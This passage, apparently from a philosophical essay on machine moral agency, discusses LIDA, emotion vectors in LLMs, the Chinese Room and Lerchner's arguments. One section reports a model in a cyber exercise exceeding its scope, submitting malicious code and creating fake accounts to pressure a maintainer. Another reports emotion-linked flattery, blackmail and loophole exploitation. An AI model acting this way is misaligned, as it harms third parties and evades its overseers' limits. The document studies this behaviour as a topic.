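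In a familiar situation, the process would stop there. Wallach and colleagues think that people make almost all their decisions this way, including moral ones. Copying the software is unfamiliar, so it sets off a longer process based on William James's account of the will. Some codelets act as proposers, some as objectors and some as supporters. A proposer wins the competition, and the idea of taking Photoshop home comes to mind. LIDA then starts a timer. Because you associate copying with stealing, the idea retrieves the rule against stealing from long-term memory. An objector brings the rule to attention, and the timer stops. Then a supporter brings up the work you could do at home for the company, and the timer starts again. If it runs out before another objection arrives, you copy the software.

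To keep this from going on forever, each codelet loses some strength whenever it gets attention, and the timer runs for slightly less time after each restart. Whichever is stronger, the temptation or the objection, will therefore outlast the other, so the rule against stealing has no special authority.

This is a believable picture of temptation, but less clearly one of weighing reasons. An excellent objection might have low activation only because the person seldom thinks about it. Wallach and colleagues accept that LIDA is morally neutral, and that an agent built on it might act on strong impulses without considering what other people need. Learning is supposed to help, because after each action a codelet compares the outcome with the prediction, and an unexpectedly bad outcome makes the same action less likely next time. A rule can also become a habit. If the agent often decides against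 copying software, it forms a node for "don't copy software without a licence", links copying to negative feelings, and eventually stops proposing it.

LIDA has a place for most of the moral capacities on the shortest list. Its feelings could supply the caring, and its objectors some of the self-control. But several of these capacities still lack a worked-out design. Wallach and colleagues say that someone would still have to design the codelets that notice morally relevant facts, such as the expression on the face of a person the system has upset. They also say full moral agency probably requires the ability to infer what others think and feel, but they don't show how to build it.

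The Photoshop decision is a hypothetical example of what LIDA would do. An earlier program, IDA, did run, and was built to find new postings for American sailors. When Wallach and colleagues wrote, Franklin's group had parts of LIDA running and had designed others. It had not implemented the process that would let LIDA monitor its own deliberation, and it had postponed work on language. Wallach and colleagues say that only building and testing a complete LIDA could show whether it had enough moral acumen to be a moral agent.

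They also ask whether a positive or negative number can replace a feeling. If a program leaves out everything bodily and keeps only a symbol for "bad", will that symbol affect choices as much as the feeling would? An experiment could answer this, because the question is about the symbol's causal role.

### A robot that learns from other people's reactions

LIDA gives feelings to a general decision-maker and lets it look up moral rules. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, start with social emotions and leave out rules, at least until the robot has language. In their basic example, a robot watches one person hit another. They want the robot to feel something like anger or compassion, work out who is responsible, and step in.

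The robot would first need some things to be good or bad for it. Balkenius and colleagues would therefore give it a simple physiology, with simulated hormones and internal variables that it has to regulate. It would then grow up among people and learn from them, somewhat as a child does but faster.

In their model, every emotion is a mixture of four ingredients. Hope is the expectation of something good and fear the expectation of something bad. Relief follows when the bad thing doesn't happen, and frustration when the good thing doesn't. The overall valence of an emotion, V, is hope plus relief, minus fear and frustration. After an event, the robot's emotional state changes according to this rule:

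V(new state) = V(what happened) − V(what the robot expected)

The robot subtracts the value it expected from the value it received. If it expects a scolding worth −3 and nothing happens, the result is 0 − (−3) = 3, and the robot is relieved. If it expects praise worth 2 and gets none, the result is −2, and it is frustrated. Shame, the expectation of contempt or ridicule, is the social version of fear, and pride is the social version of hope. The subtraction resembles the error signal in reinforcement learning, so the robot can also use its emotions to learn which actions to prefer.

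When the robot sees the blow and hears the victim cry out, it lowers the value it gives to hitting, just as if it had thrown the punch. That alone would teach it to avoid hitting, but not to help anyone. To help, it also has to remember what each action leads to, so it can search for one with the result it wants. And it has to infer what other people are trying to do, by working out what behaviour each possible goal would produce and choosing the goal that best fits what it sees. If a man's path across a room makes sense only as an attempt to reach a ball, the robot can conclude that pushing the ball towards him would help.

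This design follows one theory of how children learn not to hurt people, which is that they find other people's distress unpleasant. Balkenius and colleagues claim that such robots would be "true moral agents" within the scope of their experience. But a robot that feels shame only when it expects ridicule would feel none if it were sure that nobody would find out what it had done. It might still have learned to dislike hitting, but a guilty person also wants to make amends, whether or not anyone else knows. Balkenius and colleagues include guilt among the emotions their robot could have, but their equations define only shame and pride.

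They concede that the robot would struggle with symbolic wrongs, such as flying a flag upside down where people care about it, and that it would acquire the morals of whoever it grew up with. They cite existing systems that detect facial expressions and emotion in the voice, but they present an outline and do not report running a robot with all of these abilities.

### How a language model acquires moral judgements

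Developers don't design any part of an ordinary LLM to raise objections or represent shame. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a vast quantity of text, which includes a great deal of moral judgement in novels, news reports and forum arguments. A model will better predict how a family will react to a son who stole from his grandmother if it has learned what people think about stealing from grandmothers. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, make the same point about emotions, since a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one.

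In the second stage, post-training, developers teach the model to respond as an assistant. Often, people rate its answers, and developers then adjust the model to produce more of the kind rated highly. The raters' views about what is harmful or rude therefore affect the result, as do the developers' instructions. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the assistant to a character in a novel that the LLM is writing. Developers cannot specify how this character should act in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people in pretraining.

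An LLM thus learns from the products of human moral thought, such as verdicts, excuses and arguments, while LIDA implements a theory of the process that creates them. A machine may be able to imitate the products without anything like the process, as a parrot does on a small scale. But predicting human moral judgements accurately, over a wide enough range of cases, may require reproducing some of the thinking behind them. Fluent answers are poor evidence for either view. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls people's tendency to perceive a mind behind human-like text "linguistic pareidolia", likening it to seeing faces in clouds.

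### Small changes in wording

In 2023 Dillion and colleagues asked the LLM GPT-3.5 to rate 464 moral scenarios, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues suspected that the scenarios were too close to text the model had seen in training. They changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios to give them very different meanings. For example, a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him".

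They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original scenarios or the new ones, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four LLMs each rated both sets ten times. One of them, Centaur, is a version of Llama further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
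|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same rating to shaming an elder (−3.90) as to shaving him (−3.82), while people's average rating rose from −2.94 for shaming to 0.48 for shaving. The model also approved equally of paying off debts before buying things for oneself and paying them off before buying food for one's children. Schröder and colleagues conclude that LLMs generalise based on similar wording rather than similar meaning, and that psychologists should not use them in place of human participants.

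Schröder and colleagues' advice to psychologists is sensible, but their results are weaker evidence about what machines can do. Some of the new scenarios are very strange, and people disagreed about them. In one, a man stops his wife from "leaving earth or interacting with aliens". People's average rating was close to zero, with wide variation, while GPT-4o-mini's was −3.67. The model's rating is hardly a mistake, since the man is still controlling his wife. Llama's and Centaur's ratings also changed by more than half as much as people's did, so they depended at least partly on the meaning. Even so, the rewording affected those two models differently from people, and the answer about the beard was clearly wrong.

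All four models are far weaker than the LLMs of late 2026. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that language models used to treat "good" and "bad" as nearly the same and that such failures have become rarer as models have grown. They argue that the underlying problem remains, because training on text does not guarantee that a model will respond to something new as a person would. They report a similar failure in judging what other people believe. One researcher found that LLMs did about as well as nine-year-olds on tests of this ability, but later work showed that the models ignored small changes to the story, such as making a container transparent.

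Schröder and colleagues also cite a mathematical proof by van Rooij and colleagues that no feasible procedure can find, from observations alone, a model that responds as humans do to every possible input. If the proof is right, every LLM will sometimes respond differently from humans. But Premise 2 does not require a perfect match. Two people with all the moral capacities can disagree about many cases, and a machine could have them too and still give some answers that no human would. It is more important that the machine's judgements change when they should, and in this experiment the models' judgements often did not.

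### Emotion concepts inside an LLM

Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic searched inside one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for anything that might function like an emotion. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "guilty", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word about a character who felt that way. When an LLM processes text, each word produces a long list of numbers inside the network, called activations. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations over all its stories and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. The result was a direction in the space of possible activations, which they call an emotion vector.

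They then checked whether the vectors responded to emotion or only to emotional words. In one test, a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changes, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion vectors' activity changed with the dose. Schröder and colleagues expected LLMs to miss this kind of difference, in which the wording hardly changes but the meaning does. But people often write about overdoses, so the test does not show how the model would respond to an unfamiliar situation.

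To find out whether the vectors affect anything, the researchers gave the model pairs of activities from a set of 64 and asked which it would prefer. They used its choices to give each activity a score like a chess player's rating. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting spreadsheets 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to score lower (−0.74).

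These correlations could arise without the vectors causing the preferences, so the researchers added a vector to the model's activations while it processed half of the activities. This technique is called steering. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, about a fifth of the gap between the scores for formatting spreadsheets and being trusted. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303 on average. Across the 35 vectors tested, those most closely correlated with the model's preferences also changed those preferences most. The researchers report that emotion vectors also influence how often the model flatters users, resorts to blackmail in tests, or exploits loopholes in a task instead of doing it properly.

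Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" and say that they do not imply subjective experience. Steering shows that a certain internal state makes a certain output more likely. It cannot show whether the state is felt, because the result would be the same either way. Functionalists, though, think that causal role is what matters, and these results are some evidence that an LLM has states that play part of the role of human emotions.

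It is only part of the role. In one of the tests, a user feels terrible about forgetting his mother's birthday. If the "guilty" vector is active when the model reads this, the vector represents the user's guilt. Guilt in the full sense would have to concern the model's own wrongdoing and last long enough to change what it does later. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of an emotional state that persists in the assistant's activations. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, although the model can keep track of what each character feels by attending to earlier points. The station attendant, by contrast, kept returning to its mistake and behaved differently weeks later.

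The results are more suggestive about empathy. The researchers tested twelve user messages, including one about a dog's death and one about a break-in, and the "loving" vector was active for all of them. They consider this consistent with a tendency to give empathetic replies. If a stranger's bad news triggered a state that made a kind reply more likely, that state would have at least some of the causal role of affective empathy.

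### When judgement does not affect conduct

A system could have moral concepts and emotion-like states and still not care about its moral judgements, in that it could judge an act wrong without treating that as a reason not to do it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 attempts and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project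 and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

UK AISI later replayed the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

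A charitable reading is that the model mistakenly thought nobody real was involved, in which case its willingness to attack would not show indifference to harm. This reading is hard to reconcile with its answers to direct questions, unless it judged the facts differently while working on the task. The bad justifications are also suspicious, because they all favored permitting the attack. Haidt's social intuitionist model describes much human moral reasoning similarly, as a search for reasons to support a judgment already made.

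People also do things they admit are wrong, and some researchers think psychopathic offenders know what is wrong but do not care. A single gap between judgement and conduct would therefore not show that Mythos 5 lacks a capacity humans have. It is more serious that Mythos 5 often attacked even though it could identify, when asked, the harm to a real person. Such harm is one of the strongest moral reasons against acting, and a reasons-responsive agent that could see it would usually hold back.

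Perhaps post-training had taught the model what to say about harm, but the model could not use that knowledge during a long technical task. If so, better training might fix the problem.

Mythos 5 is only one model, and most of this evidence comes from one kind of task. Premise 2 needs only one success, so a failure like this cannot refute it. But the failure does limit what anyone can infer from a questionnaire, because a model might match people's ratings on every scenario Schröder and colleagues could devise and still act as though it had never made those judgements.

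### Whether anyone can program or teach moral sensitivity

Some philosophers think Premise 2 is false whatever engineers do. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in a 2015 paper about autonomous weapons that no list of rules captures human moral judgement. A kind person knows when honesty would be cruel and when a friend needs it, but she could not write down a principle that gives the right answer every time. They reasoned that if a computer can only follow rules, it cannot replicate her judgement.

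This argument would be strong against a machine that consulted a fixed moral code, but it is weaker against an LLM, because the rules a computer follows need not be moral rules. No one can write down how to recognise a friend's face, yet programs recognise faces by following rules about numbers. An LLM's program likewise consists of arithmetic on activations, and it could follow that arithmetic exactly and still produce moral judgements that no list of principles would predict.

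Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also suggest that, instead of rules, moral judgement may require the ability to adjust one's principles and views about cases until they fit together, the ability to see a fact as a moral consideration, moral imagination, or moral experience with a certain felt quality. They hold that robots cannot have any of these. Robots may well be unable to have felt experience, but the case against their having moral imagination is much less clear. Wallach and colleagues describe how LIDA could design a house for a wooded plot by trying out floor plans in its workspace and judging each one partly by how many trees it would save. They had not built this, but nothing in the description looks impossible to build.

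Joris Graff's 2024 version of the objection also covers machines that learn. He argues that moral competence depends on moral sensitivity, an uncodified skill of recognising which features of a situation matter and how. Machines that follow fixed rules are too rigid to have it. Machines that learn from examples have a different problem, because any set of examples fits many patterns. Children mostly pick up the right pattern because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life with the people who teach them. A machine does not share it, so it may generalise in ways nobody intended.

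In one of the original scenarios in Schröder and colleagues' experiment, someone closes a lift door before an elderly neighbour can get in. When they changed the neighbour to "an elderly mosquito", GPT-4o-mini still rated the act at −3.28. A child who understood why it is rude to shut the door on an elderly neighbour would not make that mistake.

A machine might still learn the right pattern. Balkenius and colleagues' robot would spend its early life among people and learn from their faces and voices, which would give it some share in a human form of life, though it would start without language. An LLM has no childhood, but its training text records a great deal of human life, including people's explanations of why they care about things. It is an open question whether a written record is enough, but the Tylenol result is a small piece of evidence that it can teach more than wording. People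 also learn the wrong lessons from examples. Wallach and colleagues point out that people can automatically develop negative feelings toward anyone outside their own group, but we do not usually conclude that a prejudiced person has no moral sensitivity.

Graff's argument is therefore better as a prediction than as a proof of impossibility. It gives us reason to expect that machines will go wrong in unfamiliar cases, and to test them there. He allows that they might perform adequately in limited areas of public morality, where sensitivity matters less. The station attendant would need competence beyond those areas, because the people it meets could be in almost any kind of trouble.

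## Simulating a capacity and having it

Suppose engineers built the station attendant and it passed every test of moral sensitivity anyone could think of. A sceptic could still say that a computer can simulate a storm without getting anything wet, and that the attendant likewise simulates concern for strangers without having any. Premise 3 of the argument from replication is that a system that reproduces the moral capacities has them and does not merely represent them. Whether this is true depends on how closely the system copies a person and on what each capacity consists of.

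### Three levels of copying

The least demanding copy reproduces only outward behaviour. In principle, a vast table could list every situation a woman might meet and what she would say and do in each. A machine that followed the table would stop for the same strangers she does and apologise in the same words, but nothing in it would correspond to the thoughts that lead her to do so.

A copy of a person's functional organisation has internal states that cause one another as hers do. If believing that she has hurt someone makes her feel guilty, and guilt makes her apologise, the copy has a state like the belief, which produces a state like the guilt, which produces an apology. The copy also preserves how she would have acted if she had believed something else, but not what her states are made of. The copy might match her only at the level of beliefs, wishes and feelings, which is roughly what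 LIDA's designers were aiming for, or it might match every neuron.

A copy of a person's physical mechanism has the same kinds of parts doing the same things, down to the cells and chemicals if those matter. It preserves everything about her moral capacities that depends on her body, but it would resemble a laboratory-grown brain more than a computer.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, use a simple machine to show how two systems can match in behaviour but differ in organisation. The machine has two switches, x and y, each set to 0 or 1, and it displays x. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and the current input is 1, and 0 otherwise. If both switches start at 0 and the input stays at 0, the machine displays 0 forever. But if someone directly sets y to 1 once, the display alternates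 between 0 and 1 from then on. A table listing the correct display for every possible sequence of inputs would be indistinguishable from the machine to an outside observer, but it would have no y to change.

### Storms, sums and chess games

John Searle pointed out in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to drench them. The simulation contains only numbers that represent rainfall. Lerchner (2026) similarly points out in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that a graphics chip simulating photosynthesis makes no glucose, however accurate the simulation is.

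But some simulations actually do what they simulate. If a laptop simulates a pocket calculator multiplying 12 by 12, it gets 144 and has done the multiplication just as the calculator would have. If it simulates a game of chess, choosing each side's moves in reply to the other's, one side can really checkmate the other. The lack of a board doesn't matter, since people also play chess by post and in their heads.

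A simulation has a property of the thing it simulates when that property consists in organisation and the simulation reproduces that organisation. Rain consists of water, so a simulation of rain isn't rain. But a multiplication consists of steps that lead from some numbers to another, and a game of chess consists of moves made in reply to one another under the rules, so a simulation that reproduces those steps or replies is a real multiplication or a real game. A video of a famous chess game shows all the right moves, but it isn't another game, because nothing in it would have produced a different reply if Black had moved differently.

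Other properties require more than organisation but do not require one particular material. A mechanical heart pumps blood even though it contains no muscle, but a heart simulated on a laptop does not, because pumping means moving blood. Lerchner adds that a living heart also releases hormones, which a mechanical heart does not. Whether the mechanical heart is a good enough copy depends on which of these functions matters.

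### Reasons, promises, empathy and guilt

Weighing reasons seems closer to multiplication, which a simulation actually performs, than to rain, which a simulation only represents. Suppose the attendant's errand inclines it to keep going and the stranger's distress inclines it to stop. It stops because her distress has the stronger influence, and it would have kept going if she had only been tired. Something in the attendant has then weighed the two. A functional copy could do this, but a lookup table could not, because it has no separate considerations to set against each other. However, comparing two numbers is only arithmetic unless the numbers stand for the errand and the stranger, so the attendant weighs reasons only if its states are about something.

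Keeping a promise is more like pumping blood. If the attendant tells the stranger that it will come back with a medic, it keeps its promise only if it does come back with one, partly because it said it would. If engineers ran the same program inside a simulated station, no actual stranger would get help. The attendant must also have made a promise. A departure board that shows a train leaving at 10.15 hasn't promised anything, and if people take the attendant's words the same way, it has only made a forecast. Its promises therefore depend partly on how other people take its words, which copying a single mind could not reproduce.

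Cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what someone feels, is a kind of inference, and a functional copy could probably have it. It is harder to say whether a copy could have affective empathy, because that is an emotional response. If compassion is whatever state is caused by other people's suffering and leads to helping them, a functional copy has it. But many people would say that compassion has to be felt, and then the answer depends on whether feelings consist in how a system is organised.

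Guilt raises the same problem more sharply because guilt is painful. A functional copy could have a state with the same causes and effects as guilt. A functionalist about pain would say that this state can hurt in the full sense if it is connected to the rest of the system in the right way. Anyone who rejects functionalism about pain would say that the copy could have this state without feeling guilt.

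Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that a robot also has nothing at stake. Hunger and pain matter to an animal because it has to keep itself alive, whereas a robot's values come from its engineers. This is a good reason to doubt that a robot could feel fear, but a less convincing reason to doubt that it could feel guilt, which concerns harm to someone else. A dying man with nothing left to lose can feel guilty about how he treated his brother. Bishop and Nasuto could reply that without a vulnerable body he would never have cared about anyone. That would explain how he came to feel guilt, but guilt itself might still consist of something else.

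In *Artificial Moral Cognition*, Howard and Muntean apply functionalism to morality as a whole. They defend "moral dispositional functionalism" and propose an artificial agent that develops moral dispositions as it learns patterns from data about human behaviour. If honesty is just a disposition to tell the truth, even when lying would be advantageous, then a machine with that disposition is honest and Premise 3 needs little defence. This is plausible for honesty and self-control but much less so for guilt, since a person can be disposed to apologise and make amends without feeling guilty.

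### The Chinese Room

Searle's argument threatens even the capacities that seem to consist in organisation. He argues against what he calls strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He had in mind Roger Schank's programs at Yale, which answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger answer that he did not, even though this isn't stated in the story, and Schank's programs gave the same answer.

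Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out when people outside hand certain others in, and he identifies the symbols entirely by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the symbols coming in are stories and questions, and the ones he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. The argument has three premises:

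1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran that program would understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run any such program by following its rules.
3. He would still not understand a word of Chinese.

It follows that running the right program is not enough to understand Chinese. Searle thinks the same reasoning applies to any program and any kind of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes this from a broader conclusion some people draw, that human minds are not computational systems either.

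If Searle is right, the attendant does not understand that the stranger cannot breathe, so it cannot weigh her distress against its errand. But his argument does not rule out thinking machines, since he regards the brain as one and holds that anything with equal causal powers could think too. He could accept Premise 3 for a copy of the physical mechanism while rejecting it for anything that has its capacities only because of its program.

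Proponents of the systems reply reject the first premise. They say the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

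But something can be true of a system inside Searle without being true of Searle himself. For example, a computer can run a program that imitates an old games console. The imitation console can crash while the computer keeps working, even though the console consists entirely of the computer's activity. So even if Searle does not understand Chinese, it does not follow that no system he is running understands it.

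Searle finds the idea of two systems in one head absurd. He says the part of him that understands English knows that the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. He also complains that his opponents assume the system understands. That complaint is fair, since the example of the console does not show any understanding in the room. But Searle also assumes that there is none, so the thought experiment does not settle whether the system understands.

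According to the robot reply, the system in the room does not understand Chinese because it is isolated from the world. On this view, if the program controlled a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbol for hamburgers would have some connection with hamburgers. Searle answers that anyone who makes this reply has already conceded that thinking takes more than manipulating symbols. He adds that the camera makes no difference to the man inside the robot, who just receives more symbols he does not understand. Bishop and Nasuto endorse both answers.

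The second answer works only if the understanding has to be in the man, and according to the systems reply it doesn't. The two replies are stronger together, because the thing that might understand is then the whole robot, whose symbols are connected to the world through what it sees and does. Lerchner, who otherwise sides with Searle, accepts that sensors and limbs can solve the problem of what a machine's symbols refer to, though he denies that they give the machine any experience. This matters for the attendant, because if its symbol for a medic refers to medics, it has at least part of what it needs to weigh a reason for fetching one.

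### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

David Chalmers's best-known argument on this subject starts with a conscious woman who has a terrible toothache. Suppose surgeons replace one of her neurons with a silicon chip that responds to its neighbours exactly as the neuron did. They then replace the rest one by one until her whole brain is silicon. Because each chip does what its neuron did, her functional organisation never changes, and neither does anything she says or does.

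If silicon cannot support experience, her pain must have disappeared at some point. It could have stopped suddenly, in which case a single neuron made the difference between agony and no pain. Or it could have faded, so that halfway through she had a mild ache but sincerely complained of agony, with no fault in her reasoning or attention to explain the mistake. Chalmers finds both possibilities very hard to believe and concludes that the pain would stay the same.

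*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) states Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance as the claim that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have qualitatively identical experiences. Chalmers means this as a law of nature, not a truth of logic, because he thinks we can conceive of a philosophical zombie, a being physically just like us that has no experience.

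If the argument succeeds, it supports Premise 3 for every capacity that depends on the brain alone, including felt guilt. A woman who felt guilty about missing her sister's funeral would still feel guilty after the operation. But the argument applies only to fine-grained copies. It doesn't cover the table, which has no organisation of the right kind. Nor does it cover an LLM with a state that plays part of the role of guilt, because the LLM doesn't match any human brain neuron by neuron. Anyone who relies on Chalmers's argument must therefore read Premise 2 as the claim that engineers could reproduce the workings of roughly 86 billion neurons.

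Lerchner replies that a chip that copies only a neuron's electrical firing leaves out its metabolism, which he thinks experience depends on. In his view, it is no mystery that the woman's experiences fade, because the surgeons have removed what produced them. But this reply does not explain what she would feel halfway through the operation, or why she would not notice the change.

His point about what neurons do is more troublesome. Bishop and Nasuto explain that ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also acts as a signal between neurons, and that outside the cell it breaks down into adenosine, which generally makes neurons less active over a longer period. What a neuron does next therefore depends partly on how it has been using energy. A chip that ignored this would not respond exactly as the neuron did, so it would not meet the conditions of Chalmers's argument. The surgeons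 could try to reproduce the chemical effects in the chips, but the more effects they have to include, the less obvious it is that anything except a neuron would work.

### Lerchner's argument from interpretation

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (March 2026), Lerchner argues that nobody needs a finished theory of consciousness to see that computation cannot produce it, because computation depends on someone who is already conscious. Lerchner works at the AI company Google DeepMind, though PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports that he does not speak for the company.

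He starts from the standard account of what it is for a device to run a program. The device passes from one physical state, p, to another, p′. A mapping, f, assigns each physical state to a state of the program:

f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′

The device runs the program if A′ is the state that should follow A under the program's rules. Lerchner asks where the mapping comes from. A transistor settles at a stable voltage by itself, but the voltage varies slightly, so someone has to decide that 2.0 volts and 2.1 volts count as the same symbol. Someone also has to decide what the symbols mean, because the same series of voltages could represent a melody, the same melody played backwards, or a stream of share prices, and the voltages alone don't determine which.

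Lerchner calls whoever supplies the mapping a mapmaker. A mapmaker needs concepts, and Lerchner thinks concepts come from experience, so nobody can have the concept of red without having experienced red. He concludes that physics must give rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation. Functionalists put computation before consciousness, and he compares this to expecting a map to produce the person who drew it.

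He also argues that the meaning of a symbol has no effect on what a computer does. A logic gate switches because the voltage crosses a threshold, and it would switch the same way if the symbol meant something else. If the computer prints "I am in pain", the voltages explain the printing without any reference to pain.

His conclusion is about experience and does not depend on biology. He allows that an artificial system with the right physical dynamics could be conscious, though not because of its program. Like Searle, then, he could accept Premise 3 for some copies of the physical mechanism. But on his account of concepts, a machine that has never seen red has no concept of red. Presumably, then, a machine that has never experienced anything has no concept of wrongness and could not act for moral reasons.

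This is the least secure part of Lerchner's argument. *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites Alex Bogdan's objection that Lerchner treats having a concept as if it already required consciousness, which risks settling the question by definition. A person born blind can know a great deal about red, including that it is a colour, that it is closer to orange than to green, and that people use it for warnings. She may lack something that sighted people have, but it would be odd to say that she cannot reason about red. The concept of wrongness seems to depend even less on one kind of experience.

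### The replies to Lerchner

Ma and Kanai agree with Lerchner that the labels are up to us, but deny that this makes the device's organisation up to us as well. An engineer can choose to call a voltage "1", but the device determines whether that voltage opens a gate and how the gate then affects the rest of the circuit. Two engineers who label the voltages differently will still make the same predictions about the effects of raising a voltage. But if they disagree about which parts of the circuit affect which others, an experiment can show that one of them is wrong.

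This is a good answer to Lerchner's melody example, which works only because he considers a single series of voltages. A real computer would have gone through a different series if its input had been different, and the way its voltages depend on its input is the same whether people interpret them as music or as share prices. Lerchner expects this answer and argues that picking out a physical state as a "hidden state" or a "readout" already requires a mapmaker. Ma and Kanai reply that scientists must choose which variables to study, but that a poor choice makes predictions fail, which an unusual label never does.

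Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner against the similar view that computation is a real property of physical mechanisms. They argue that if a brain and a chip perform the same computation, it must be an abstract type that both belong to, and someone has to decide what belongs to that type. But a property that is abstract and shared by different objects may still not depend on an observer. Coins and plates are both round, for example, and although people decided what counts as round, their decision didn't give the coin its shape.

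A better objection is that a system's organisation could be real and still mean nothing to the system. The evidence cited is a robot that Nasuto and colleagues built, which was controlled by living rat neurons growing on a grid of electrodes. The robot showed no sign of understanding or agency, and Bishop and Nasuto conclude that neurons do not carry meaning when they are cut off from a living body. The experiment is weak support for the objection, because a small culture of neurons might fail to understand anything either because it lacks a body or because it lacks the organisation of a brain.

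The LessWrong essay gives a different reply to Lerchner's claim that meaning has no effect on what a computer does. It argues that a robot's information processing can close a gripper around a cup, just as a person's thinking can move her hand, so thinking, unlike a simulated storm, can have effects outside the simulation. Lerchner could still say that voltages closed the gripper, but a similar point applies to the hand. A neuron fires because charged particles cross its membrane, and physiologists can describe the whole process without mentioning experiences such as pain. Lerchner answers that in the brain, the experience is itself physical. A functionalist can likewise say that a machine's guilt is a physical state, which counts as guilt because of what it does. If being physical allows an experience to affect what a brain does, it is hard to see why it could not allow a mental state to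 affect what a computer does.

None of these replies shows that a machine could feel anything. Kanai and Ma prove that if a conscious property depends only on a system's own causal organisation, then any system with the same organisation has that property, even if people call it a simulation. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions. Supporters of integrated information theory, for example, would deny that consciousness is such a property. They think it depends on the causal structure of the hardware, and that an ordinary computer could simulate a brain perfectly without having the right structure. So neither Lerchner nor his critics have shown whether organisation is sufficient for experience, though Chalmers's argument is still the best reason to think it might be.

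### What Premise 3 needs

A copy of the physical mechanism would satisfy Premise 3 even if functionalism were false. If scientists grew an artificial brain with the same cells, chemistry and connections as a human one, and gave it a suitable body, Searle and Lerchner could both agree that it had human capacities. But most people who ask whether AI can be a moral agent are asking about computers, and for computers the premise depends on functionalism.

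The premise requires functionalism only about the capacities on the list of moral capacities, not about the whole mind. On the shortest list, these are the five from noticing what matters morally to self-control. Functionalism is most plausible for these, provided that a machine's states can be about the world. Even caring may qualify, because on that list it means only that judging an act wrong counts against doing it, which is a causal role. The longest list adds compassion, guilt and indignation. If those have to be felt, a defender of the premise must either defend functionalism about feelings or accept that the premise is false for ordinary computers.

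She could instead remove guilt and the other emotions from the list, arguing that Premise 3 need only be true of the capacities that moral agency requires. This is reasonable, but to keep the argument valid, she must also remove the emotions from Premise 4. She then has to show that a being could be a moral agent even if it had never felt sorry for anyone or guilty about anything.

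## Is moral behaviour enough?

A machine that had never felt sorry for anyone might still treat people well. If the station attendant reliably helped strangers for years, a defender of machine moral agency could offer its behaviour as evidence that it notices distress and weighs reasons, much as we infer these things about one another. This would leave the argument from replication unchanged, but she would need a way to tell moral capacities from a good imitation. Or she could make the bolder claim that moral agency requires only behaving well, reliably and in enough different situations, whatever produces the behaviour. If that were true, nobody would need to list human moral capacities or prove that machines have them.

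### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders defended a version of the bolder claim in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They begin with what they call a level of abstraction, which is a choice of which features of a system to observe. Someone buying a car looks at its price and mileage, while a mechanic looks at the engine. Floridi and Sanders think that a system is an agent only relative to a level of abstraction, and that at that level it must have three properties:

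- Interactivity: it responds to its environment by changing its state, and it affects the environment in turn.
- Autonomy: it can also change its state without a stimulus from outside.
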